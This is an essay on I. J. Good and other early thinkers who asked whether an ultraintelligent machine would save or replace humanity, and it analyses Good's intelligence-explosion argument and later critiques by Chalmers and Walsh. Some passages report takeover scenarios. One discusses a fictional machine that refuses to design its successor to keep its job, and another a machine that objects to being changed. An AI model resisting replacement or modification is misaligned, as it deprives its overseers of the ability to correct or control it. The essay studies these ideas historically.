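# Early thinkers on whether an ultraintelligent machine would save or replace the human race

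## The question and the people who asked it

In the 1960s and 1970s, a few scientists and writers asked what would happen to humanity if someone built a machine that surpassed every human being in every intellectual activity. The British statistician I. J. Good called this an ultraintelligent machine, and he wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building one early. Other authors, and Good himself at other times, thought the machine might leave people with nothing to do or drive them to extinction.

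In *The Ignorance Explosion*, an article in the journal *Leonardo*, the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz (1974) wrote that the "survival of man may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", or that the machine might instead "take over and render the human race redundant or develop another form of life". He thought a "merely intelligent man" was unlikely ever to predict the impact of such a device, though he found it hard to resist speculating. lukeprog (2012) quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject.

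The remark contains three claims. The survival claim is that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The replacement claim is that such a machine would take over and leave humans redundant, extinct or succeeded by another form of life. The unpredictability claim is that no human can forecast the machine's impact. These claims are logically independent, though people who discuss the subject often shift from one to another.

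The survival claim is that humanity will perish from some other cause if the machine is not built. The replacement claim is that humanity will lose its place if the machine is built. If only the survival claim is true, the machine would rescue humanity. If only the replacement claim is true, humanity would have managed without the machine, and building it would be an avoidable disaster. If both are true, humanity is lost without the machine and displaced by it. Displacement need not mean death, since a machine might keep people alive through some catastrophe and then do all their work and make all their decisions. Both claims could also be false, if humanity neither needs the machine nor loses by it.

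The unpredictability claim is about human knowledge, so it is compatible with every one of these outcomes. The other two claims do not depend on it, since a careful forecaster might work out in advance that the machine would save people or supplant them. But a person who accepts the unpredictability claim cannot also claim to know that the machine would replace us, even if it eventually does. The survival claim partly avoids this problem, because it forecasts that humanity will perish without the machine, which is a matter of ordinary human affairs and requires no insight into a superior mind. Lukasiewicz avoided contradicting himself by writing "may depend" in his sentence on survival. That sentence otherwise repeats almost exactly the opening sentence of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which has "depends".

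### What counts as an ultraintelligent machine

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It would have to far outdo the best mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at diplomacy. Designing machines is also an intellectual activity, so Good expected that once machines could design better machines, their intelligence would grow rapidly in what he called an "intelligence explosion".

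A machine that excels in only one field does not qualify, however far ahead it is, and neither does a fast calculator. Electronic computers already did arithmetic far better than people when Good was writing. In a sentence reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he credited machines with greater speed and accuracy in routine calculation but considered people more imaginative. He thought computer components would probably come to pulse about a million times faster than the brain's, but he did not expect speed alone to close that gap. An ultraintelligent machine would still need to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working simultaneously.

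The philosopher Nick Bostrom later distinguished between kinds of superintelligence, a newer word for much the same idea, in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for readers of the book, a "speed superintelligence" does what a human does but faster, while a "quality superintelligence" can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Good's definition does not settle whether a speed superintelligence would count as ultraintelligent. A human mind running a million times faster would reach the answer before any living person, but it might never have a thought that a person with enough time could not have.

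An ultraintelligent machine also differs from a machine of ordinary human ability. B. V. Bowden, a British scientist, had argued that there was no point in building the latter, because it is easier to produce human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost. Their disagreement is about price, which the phrase "human-level" tends to hide. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, another set of notes on Bostrom's book, points out that a machine that matches people at any price is quite different from one that does so at the price of a human, especially in its immediate social effects.

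In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good also allowed that machine intelligence might reach a limit, leaving people with machines that combined modest intelligence with an immense memory. These would be "fantastically useful" for finding information, and they would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed. Most of the work, however, would look uninspired by the standards of gifted people. Such a machine might well transform research and commerce, but it would not meet the 1965 definition, under which a machine is measured against the cleverest human in each activity.

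Good's definition covers only the machine's performance, not whether it is conscious or what it wants. He was following the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 had set aside metaphysical questions by defining thinking, for his purposes, as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter as a human would. An ultraintelligent machine therefore need not feel anything and could have any aims at all, so the definition alone gives no reason to expect that it would save the human race or replace it.

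### Computers around 1960

No computer of the time came near this standard. Good noted that by 1962 programs could play draughts and prove elementary theorems. He thought some of the proofs were better than any the programmers would have found, and gave an example from school geometry. The theorem is that if a triangle AOB has equal sides OA and OB, its angles at A and B are also equal. The proof compares the triangle with its own mirror image, BOA. The two have equal sides OA and OB and the same angle at O, so they are congruent (identical in shape and size), and the angle at A must equal the angle at B. The proof is short because it needs none of the extra lines that a pupil would usually draw. But Good named neither the program nor the people who wrote it, so his account is weak evidence of what a computer had done unaided.

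Some machines could also learn a little. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed the Perceptron, a network of simple artificial neurons that adjusted itself through training. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote in his *Summa Technologiae* of 1964, quoted in nworbmot's *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, that networks with randomly connected elements could learn to recognise simple flat figures, such as digits or letters. Language was much further off. Good thought that people would be able to program a computer in ordinary typed sentences if, and only if, nearly perfect mechanical translation became possible, which would require a deep analysis of meaning. He noted that the programming languages of the day barely dealt with the logic of analogy, and conceded that programs had so far produced little "really original 'thought'".

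According to Good, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible when Turing took up the subject around 1950. He attributed this to "biological induction", presumably the inference that because every intelligent thing so far had been alive, every future one would be too. The doubters also liked to say that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. Good granted that this had been a useful way to explain the early machines to newcomers, but by 1962 he thought it was becoming less convincing. He argued that a program that changes itself by reinforcing whatever has worked before can reach decisions whose logic its designers do not fully understand, and that people would tend to call such decisions judgements.

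This enthusiast's account of his opponents leaves out any better reasons they may have had. His reply also proves less than he needed, because a program can surprise its author at draughts without being any closer to surpassing people at everything else.

### I. J. Good

Good came to the subject through codebreaking. According to the Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, he arrived at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, on 27 May 1941, having just finished his doctorate at Cambridge. He joined Hut 8, where Turing worked and which attacked the German naval ciphers. In his curriculum vitae, Good (2004) described himself as the main statistician at Bletchley under Turing and two later chiefs, and called all three "friendly bosses". He lectured on mathematics and electronic computing at Manchester University from 1945 to 1948, then spent eleven years at Government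 Communications Headquarters, the British signals intelligence agency. He advised the computer company IBM for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959, and his work there included evaluating the Perceptron. He was at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when he published his 1965 paper. He moved to Virginia Tech as professor of statistics in 1967 and died in 2009, aged 92.

Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) credits I. J. Good with fundamental contributions to Bayesian inference, a way of revising probabilities as evidence comes in. He based this work partly on ideas from his work on the German Enigma cipher. He also expressed his beliefs about machines as odds, calling it "odds on", for example, that machine intelligence had no ceiling. Such odds state how strongly a well-informed person believes something, and nobody had a record of past cases from which to calculate them.

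His writings on the question extend over three decades:

- 1951: a remark in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, which Good later cited in support of the idea that intelligent machines would bring an "explosive" development in science.
- 1959: an IBM research report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, Good expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one, and left open whether it would lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race".
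- 1962: the essay on social implications, in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology that he edited himself. He imagined machines that would take on the hardest problems of science and offer political advice, and he wanted the United Nations to control them.
- 1965: the paper on the first ultraintelligent machine, in the series *Advances in Computers*. Its own footnote, which the blog post flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes, traces it to talks of 1962 and 1963 and a first draft of April 1963. Most of its sections deal with memory, meaning and networks of neurons.
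- 1970: Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, stressed both the promise and the dangers of the machine and proposed an association to deal with the dangers.
- 1982: a discussion of ethical machines, in which, as lukeprog quotes him, he would not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the problems of philosophy.

Good wrote of extermination in 1959, six years before he wrote that survival depended on the machine, so his works don't fit a simple story of a young optimist who grew afraid. James Barrat observes in Gizmodo that books and essays on the subject regularly quote Good's definition but almost always leave out the 1965 paper's opening sentence, which is about survival. In the same opening paragraph, Good hints at the unpredictability claim when he writes that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones,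 "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### The other participants

Several people had raised parts of the question before him. The English writer Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that people were building machines that would succeed them. Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his further remark that, even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power, the species ought to feel "greatly humbled". The mathematician John von Neumann proposed in 1949 that, above a certain level of complexity, automata could build other automata more complex than themselves.

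Among Good's contemporaries, Lem argued in 1964 that since blind evolution had produced human intelligence, engineers might imitate the process and improve on it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, predicted in 1966 that rapid evolution would begin once programs could genuinely improve themselves. That same year, the novelist Dennis Feltham Jones, in *Colossus*, and a writer named Cade both described rival states that build superhuman machines to gain an advantage and end up ruled by them. In *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke told Playboy's mass readership that of all man's ancient dreams the thinking machine was the one "most fraught with promise and peril". The director Stanley Kubrick had consulted Good for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film based on Clarke's work, which came out the same year.

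Lukasiewicz was an outsider to computing. His publisher's note, *Julius Lukasiewicz* (Dundurn), lists journalism, engineering, Polish activism and photography among his occupations. His main subject was the growing gap between what science produces and what one person can grasp. He called this the ignorance explosion, and later used the phrase as the title of a book.

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that a culture has little choice but to build intelligent machines if it is to withstand plagues, asteroids and other dangers, even though the machines threaten human existence. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that greater-than-human intelligence would make the future unforeseeable beyond a certain point, which he called the "singularity". *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and notes that von Neumann had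 used the word "singularity" earlier, though apparently for normal technical progress rather than the creation of a superhuman mind.

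## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good published three different versions of his argument for an intelligence explosion, in 1959, 1962 and 1965. Von Neumann had reached part of the idea ten years before the first, though his subject was complexity, not intelligence.

### Von Neumann's critical size

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann discussed a puzzle about automata, machines that run by themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. An automaton that builds another seems to need a complete description of it and rules for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet today's organisms descend from much simpler ones.

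*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes von Neumann's answer, which was that each observation holds on one side of a threshold. Below a "critical size" automata can build only simpler ones, but above it the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Von Neumann guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, where a part is something like a switch, a rigid rod or a contracting "muscle". He admitted that nobody could yet define complexity properly.

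He supported the claim with a design. Machine A can build anything from a coded description, machine B can copy any description, and a controller C runs the two in order. The whole assembly, A+B+C, starts with a description of itself. C has B copy the description, has A build a new A+B+C from one copy, then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases the machine. The assembly has reproduced itself, although none of its three parts could do so alone. If the description also covers an extra device D, the offspring will have a part that the parent lacked. A random change in the description of D will pass to later generations, though most random changes elsewhere in the description would leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

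*From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes von Neumann's aim as a machine that could do useful tasks besides reproducing, with the tasks growing more complex through evolution. His automata don't need to understand what they build, and improvement comes from copying accidents, not from the parent's intelligence. Good's machines differ mainly in that they improve their successors by thinking about how to do it. A later mathematical paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, proved that a threshold exists for entities that generate others of their kind, and that in most cases the capacity to generate shrinks irreversibly from parent to descendant. That result supports von Neumann on reproduction but has no bearing on whether intelligent machines can design more intelligent ones.

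### The versions of 1951, 1959 and 1962

Good's earliest remark on the subject comes from his 1951 review of a book on computers by D. R. Hartree. He wrote that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it "could do its own programming" (quoted in *recursive self-improvement*, a page of quotations). Good identified only a threshold here, and programming is a smaller task than designing a whole machine.

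Good described an intelligence explosion at the end of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture he gave at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. He imagined a "good enough" machine, costing perhaps $100 million, which its owners would use to design a better one. He wrote that an explosion would then "clearly occur" and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He did not say how good the first machine would have to be, or why an explosion would clearly follow.

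Good also gave a different reason to expect sudden change. He thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it came near a "critical size". People would then go from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones in a very short time. This could happen even if human engineers designed every machine, because the arrival of a useful brain after a long series of useless ones would look abrupt to everyone outside the laboratory. He therefore thought researchers should work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

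"Critical size" and "explosion" both echo von Neumann, but Good may not have taken them from him. The only von Neumann work in the lecture's reference list is not the one these terms echo, and both terms were familiar at the time from nuclear chain reactions. In 1965 Good compared the brain to an atomic reactor that needs something to keep it in check.

In the same lecture, Good defined learning in a way that fits the explosion well, though he did not connect the two. An organisation with an aim learns if it changes its procedure in response to experience in ways that tend to improve the procedure. The method of making those changes is itself a procedure, which he called "type II", and the organisation can learn to improve that too, and so on upwards. A machine might even reward itself for finding a better way to classify its experiences, and so improve without outside help, but it would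 need a measure of what counts as better. Good thought such a measure was hard to supply in general, but that even a crude measure of simplicity would be worth having. A machine that designs its own successor would also need such a measure, to compare the intelligence of two designs.

Good's 1962 essay starts the argument well below human intelligence, where he thought most of the difficulty lay. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which he allotted only a million to human form. He suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which could not play draughts. Anyone who managed this could probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense. A small percentage more would pay for a "baby Newton" or better. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built,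 and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

At this point in the 1962 essay, the explosion is in science. In a note, Good explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science, and he expected medicine, for example, to make giant strides every month. This is a weaker claim than one about runaway growth of intelligence, because a large number of baby Newtons who never improved on their own design might be enough to make it true.

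The argument from lizard to Newton assumes that evolutionary time is a fair guide to difficulty and that whatever works in a small brain will work in a big one. Good recorded a warning about the second assumption from a correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, who thought that experiments on artificial neural networks with too few components could be very misleading. Fairthorne compared this to the "scale effect" in mechanical engineering. If he was right, building a machine with a lizard's intelligence would give an engineer little guidance on building one with a baby's.

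By 1965 Good thought that most of the struggle would lie in building a machine as intelligent as an ape, where earlier he had said a lizard. He reasoned that a baby becomes familiar with objects and sounds before it can do anything adults would call clever, and he found this more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development. On either account, a machine with an animal's intelligence would already be most of the way to genius.

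### The argument of 1965

The 1965 paper dispenses with lizards and babies. Good defined the ultraintelligent machine in one sentence and derived the explosion in the next, so much of the reasoning is left to the reader. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. (This is the definition.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (Stated.)
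3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design machines far better than any human can. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Human beings will have designed the first ultraintelligent machine. (Unstated, though the rest of the paper assumes it.)
5. Machines better than the first one are possible, and a designer far superior to its makers could find one. (Unstated.)
6. The first ultraintelligent machine can therefore design a machine better than itself. (From 3, 4 and 5.)
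7. A machine that is more intelligent overall is also better at designing machines. (Unstated.)
8. The machine will use this ability, and someone or something will build what it designs. (Unstated.)
9. The improvements go on for many generations without dwindling away or taking longer and longer to achieve. (Unstated.)
10. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind. (Good's conclusion.)

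Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", but this does not quite follow from his definition, which guarantees only that the machine is a far better designer than any human. The argument works if we add that humans designed the first such machine. If that machine is the best they can design, a far better designer should be able to improve on it, provided there is room for improvement.

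The assumption that improvements keep coming separates an explosion from ordinary progress. Suppose each new machine's improvement on the last is half the size of the previous improvement. There would be infinitely many improvements, but their total would never exceed twice the first (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong because the definition guarantees none of the argument's unstated premises. Later objections are mainly to those premises.

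The argument also describes only what would happen if someone built an ultraintelligent machine, and gives no reason to think that anyone will. Good separately judged that success was more likely than not within the century. One of his reasons, in the 1959 lecture, was that evolution had produced the brain blindly and wastefully, while engineers could direct their own selection process intelligently. Another was that electronic parts might soon be more reliable than nerve cells, as well as far faster.

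Good also had a reason to think the human advantage in imagination would not last. In chess, he observed, many ideas that require some imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. A program that had made enough of these ideas routine might seem imaginative to observers and even to its own programmer. He thought something similar was true of other kinds of thinking, though he gave no second example.

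Good concluded from the intelligence explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

### How Good thought people would build the machine

Most of the 1965 paper is about the first ultraintelligent machine, which people would have to design themselves. Good expected it to consist largely of a vast network of artificial neurons, with a large store of information and an ordinary computer to handle work that people could reduce to formal rules. In 1959 he had compared this division of labour with the one between the conscious and the unconscious mind.

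Good began his case for a network by comparing computers with the brain. The human cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. Good expected computers to be a million times faster than neurons, but a machine that did one thing at a time would still be about 5,000 times slower than five billion neurons working together. He did not regard this as conclusive, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may perform many more operations than a machine made of reliable parts would need. But he thought it wasteful to leave most of a machine idle at any moment, and he assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be ultraparallel.

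According to Good, no one can learn more than about ten million statements in a lifetime. A computer of the time could already store that many without much difficulty, but finding the right one was a problem. An educated vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, and a machine that searched through their associations one after another would be hopelessly slow. People seem to search in parallel. One sign is that the effort of recalling a word appears to grow only with the logarithm of its frequency rank, whereas the effort of searching through a list would grow in proportion to the rank.

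Good suggested connecting so many parts by giving each artificial neuron a tiny short-range radio. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to the same or nearly the same frequency, and closer tuning would strengthen the connection.

Good had already looked closely at Rosenblatt's Perceptron, the best-known network of the day, and found little solid evidence about it. In the 1959 lecture, he reported that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about it and that, as far as Good knew, nobody had properly published the experiments. The device could apparently tell whether a shape lay in the left or right half of its field of view, and it was rumoured to distinguish squares from circles. Good still thought the approach reasonable.

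#### The subassembly theory

Good's own contribution was a theory of how a network might hold memories and meanings. It builds on the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that keep one another firing for about half a second. While it fires, the assembly reduces activity in the rest of the cortex, so that only one assembly dominates at a time. Good proposed that each assembly contains smaller, more tightly connected groups, which he called subassemblies. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. They are too weak to reach consciousness, but they help determine which assembly fires next.

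His example was a person reciting the digits of pi from memory. Suppose the brain has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. The digit 5 follows 415926 in pi, but 5 does not always follow 6, so the brain cannot work out the next digit from the last one alone. According to the theory, each of the last six digits leaves behind subassemblies that have died away to different degrees, and the brain produces the 5 from the whole pattern of what remains.

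Good explained meaning in the same way. A statement's meaning to a listener is the set of tendencies it leaves to think or do one thing rather than another. Physically, these tendencies are the subassemblies that remain active. Two statements have nearly the same meaning if they leave similar sets of tendencies. Storing meanings also saves a lot of space. If each of two ideas can be worded in a hundred ways, a figure Good called a pure guess, a brain that stored the wordings would need 10,000 links to associate the ideas, while a brain that stored meanings would need one.

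He also gave recall a mathematical form. Let D be a memory and W₁ and W₂ two clues to it. Then

log P(D | W₁ and W₂) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁) + I(D : W₂) − I(D, W₁, W₂)

where P(D) is the probability that D is the memory wanted before there are any clues, and I(D : W₁) is the logarithm of the factor by which the first clue multiplies that probability. The last term corrects for any interaction between the clues, such as their repeating the same information. Suppose a name starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, one clue makes it ten times as likely and another twenty times. If the correction is zero, the probability rises to 200 in 1,000, or one in five. Good suggested that in the brain the subassemblies which two assemblies share might represent the terms for the clues. He slightly preferred a variant in which the strength of a link measures how far one assembly tends to cause another to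 fire.

The theory was meant to remove an obstacle to building the first ultraintelligent machine. One could try to give a machine the meanings of words by inventing a language in which every statement has a single standard form. Good thought this would be extremely difficult and perhaps logically impossible. He also wrote that "perhaps it would require an ultraintelligent machine to do it", which would make the plan circular. A network might instead learn meanings for itself, as a child does, so its designers would not have to solve every problem about meaning first.

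#### Training and design

People would teach the machine by rewarding and punishing it. Good proposed that each connection should have a fixed set of possible strengths. A connection that helped to make a neuron fire would have a small chance of moving up a step, and an unused connection would have a small chance of moving down. If every use strengthened a connection, the network would change too fast to be useful. He also recommended making the machine partly a robot, with artificial limbs and senses of sight and touch, so that a human could teach it more easily.

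Good thought that money could partly make up for a lack of ingenuity. A well-designed machine with a billion components might become ultraintelligent through education, and so might a much more carelessly designed one with ten thousand times as many. But some design was essential, and without better theory the amount of experiment needed "might be prohibitive". He did not ask whether later machines would also need to experiment to design their successors. If they had to build and train each design to test it, each generation would take time, however clever its designer was.

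None of this is evidence that the machine would work. Good gave no detailed design, called the paper speculative and described its conclusions as mainly his own opinions. However, the explosion argument does not depend on the subassembly theory, because it applies to any machine that meets his definition of ultraintelligent, even one with a quite different design.

### Objections that Good answered

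Bowden objected on British television in August 1962 that it is easier to produce ordinary human brains in the usual way. Good's own figures support this. In 1965 he estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, and nobody would pay that for one more person of ordinary ability. But he thought Bowden had overlooked the explosion. Good guessed that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent machine, which would go on to design others.

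Good did not explain how he arrived at the factor of two. It resembles his earlier guess that a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than an ordinary baby, and his remark in the 1959 lecture that a chimpanzee has almost as many cortical neurons as a human gives it some support. If a small difference in hardware separates chimpanzees from people, perhaps doubling the hardware would increase intelligence a great deal. But in the 1965 paper Good also cited an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. If they are not, more neurons are not enough, and it is unclear what the second hundred billion dollars would buy. The reply to Bowden can still hold if the factor is not exactly two, as long as the step up from human ability is affordable and the machines designed afterwards are worth the price.

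Another objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment, until it had changed "out of all recognition". This works for the machine in the story, which would keep its job, but it is less convincing for a machine that objects to being changed. It may also weaken the explosion, since Good wrote that such a machine would improve "gradually", and adding equipment to an old design is more limited than starting afresh. Added equipment would not necessarily give the machine the far more economical design that the baby Newton of 1962 was supposed to produce.

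Finally, machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In a note to his 1962 essay, Good considered why a brain might not work above a certain size. A very large one might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", much as a business or a country can be too big. This would explain why genius is supposedly close to madness and why people in general are not more intelligent. Good preferred other explanations. Geniuses might go mad because people often mistreat them in their youth. Human intelligence might be limited because neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and because a bigger head would make a person top-heavy, while a taller body to carry it would strain the bones. Machines don't have skeletons, so if these are the real limits on human intelligence, they give no reason to expect a similar limit on machines.

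This is a strong reply to anyone who infers a ceiling on machine intelligence from the size of the human brain, but it doesn't address the worry about organisation. Good thought a ceiling unlikely, though he did not claim to have ruled it out. If there was one, he thought the main hope for an explosive development of the arts and sciences would be to breed men and women of exceptional genius, who might then find a way past the ceiling.

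One of his fellow editors added a further doubt in brackets at the end of the essay. Some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, which able scientists had studied for decades without settling anything, and in which human investigators might get useful clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. The example has not aged well, but the doubt does not depend on it, because even a machine far more intelligent than any human might still have to wait for the result of an experiment.

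## Whether the explosion follows from its premises

Good left out several premises that his argument needs. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out a fuller version, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong.

### Chalmers's restatement

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. What he called AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

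1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. There will therefore be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a legal ban or a machine's lack of interest in having a successor could do this. Chalmers did not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because the argument would then conclude only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which is close to trivial. If machines try to design better ones but lack the ability, the argument has failed.

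The conclusion of Chalmers's argument, unlike that of Good's, is that superintelligence is coming unless a defeater intervenes. But Chalmers allowed decades for the step from AI+ to AI++. Forty years of steady improvement would fit his conclusion, and few people would call that an explosion. To argue for a faster rise, he needed the further premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

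### Whether people can build the first machine

Chalmers's main reason to expect AI is that the brain is a machine. He thought people would eventually be able to emulate it, that is, simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the emulation would be AI. The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose have denied that a computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replied that his argument does not require a conventional computer. Penrose, for example, believes that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can carry out, but engineers might build a machine that uses them too. Other philosophers, including John Searle, object that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. This objection does not affect the argument, because Good's definition covers only performance.

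Chalmers also argued, as Good had, that engineers should be able to outdo blind evolution. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence may be so hard to evolve that it has arisen in very few places in the universe. Anyone who asks how hard it is must live in one of those places, so our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers largely accepted this objection in a later reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, and decided to rely mainly on the argument from emulation. Good's argument from evolution has the same weakness, and he had no argument from emulation to use instead.

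Chalmers assumed, for the step from AI to AI+, that people would create AI by an "extendible" method, one they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation, Chalmers's best reason to expect AI, has a similar problem. A better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same mind, so emulation does not lead directly to AI+. He answered that researchers could experiment on emulated brains, or run them faster, and so find an extendible method. He thought machine learning and artificial evolution would be extendible from the start.

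Toby Walsh (2016), an AI researcher, disputed this last point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth would follow. He argued that people confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. A system that learns to recognise speech does not learn to improve its learning algorithm, and by 2016 any improvements to deep learning, the leading method, had come from human researchers. People, too, can learn a particular skill far more easily than they can learn to learn better, and average performance on IQ tests has risen only slowly over a century.

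The objection succeeds against the assumption that any human-level AI will soon improve itself. It is much weaker against Good's argument, because his machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including research on learning algorithms. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because a machine might be able to edit its own program, while nobody can edit their own neurons.

Walsh also objected that the usual argument assumes people are clever enough to design a machine that can start the process. Human intelligence is one point on a range that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and nothing obvious marks it as the level needed. Chalmers had considered a similar possibility, which he called "failure of takeoff", and thought it unlikely because people can already program and can probably learn to emulate brains. Good's argument avoids this objection only because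 it begins after someone has built the first machine.

### Whether better designers keep producing better machines

Chalmers thought the most crucial assumption in his argument was the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build another at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, 49 generations are enough, since 1.1 to the 49th power is a little over 100. The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine that people can build, and for as many generations as superintelligence requires.

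A simple example shows how much depends on it. Suppose a machine's capability starts at 1 and its first redesign takes two years.

| Gain in each generation | Time for each generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Half as long as the last | About 58 after ten generations, in just under four years |
| 50% | Two years every time | About 58 after ten generations, in 20 years |
| 50% | Twice as long as the last | About 58 after ten generations, in 2,046 years |
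| 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on | Any | Never more than about 2.4 |

If each of ten generations improves capability by 50%, capability grows by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7. If the generations take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, any number of them will take less than four years in total. If the first takes two years and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the ten take 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 years. If the first gain is 50% and each later gain is half the one before, capability rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.88, 2.11 and 2.24, and levels off at 2.38 however long the generations take.

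Good's stated premises are compatible with all four rows, because in each a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. But the growth resembles what most people mean by an explosion only when the generations keep getting shorter.

#### Diminishing returns

Walsh thought something like the last row was realistic, because AI systems often improve quickly at first and then become much harder to improve. He put the limit for halving gains at double the original intelligence, rather than the table's 2.4 times, because he added the gains to the original amount instead of compounding them.

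Returns can also diminish without creating a ceiling. If the gains are 50%, 25%, 16.7%, 12.5% and so on, with the nth gain equal to 1 divided by 2n, capability eventually passes any given number, but slowly. It reaches only 3.7 after ten generations and needs about 2,600 to reach 58. An opponent of the explosion therefore needs to show only that progress becomes difficult enough, not that machine intelligence has a limit.

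Walsh took another reason for slow progress from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. Allen argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need, which he called the "complexity brake". If the remaining problems get harder faster than designers get better, a machine that is twice as good at research would make less progress than its predecessor.

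The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the gains in Chalmers's argument might shrink with each generation, so that intelligence approached a limit. Chalmers replied that he had already excluded this by requiring each machine to exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. That keeps the argument valid but doesn't show that real machines would meet the requirement. Chalmers accepted that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. However, he expected a 10% increase in ability to produce breakthroughs worth more than 10% in the next generation. He noted that a modest advantage in design ability over the average person had enabled Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important.

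The example of Turing lends some support to the proportionality thesis but does not establish it. It shows that a small difference between designers can make a large difference to what they design. But the thesis is about how good the resulting machine is at designing its successor, and Turing's computers could not design computers. David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the hypothesis depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for scepticism.

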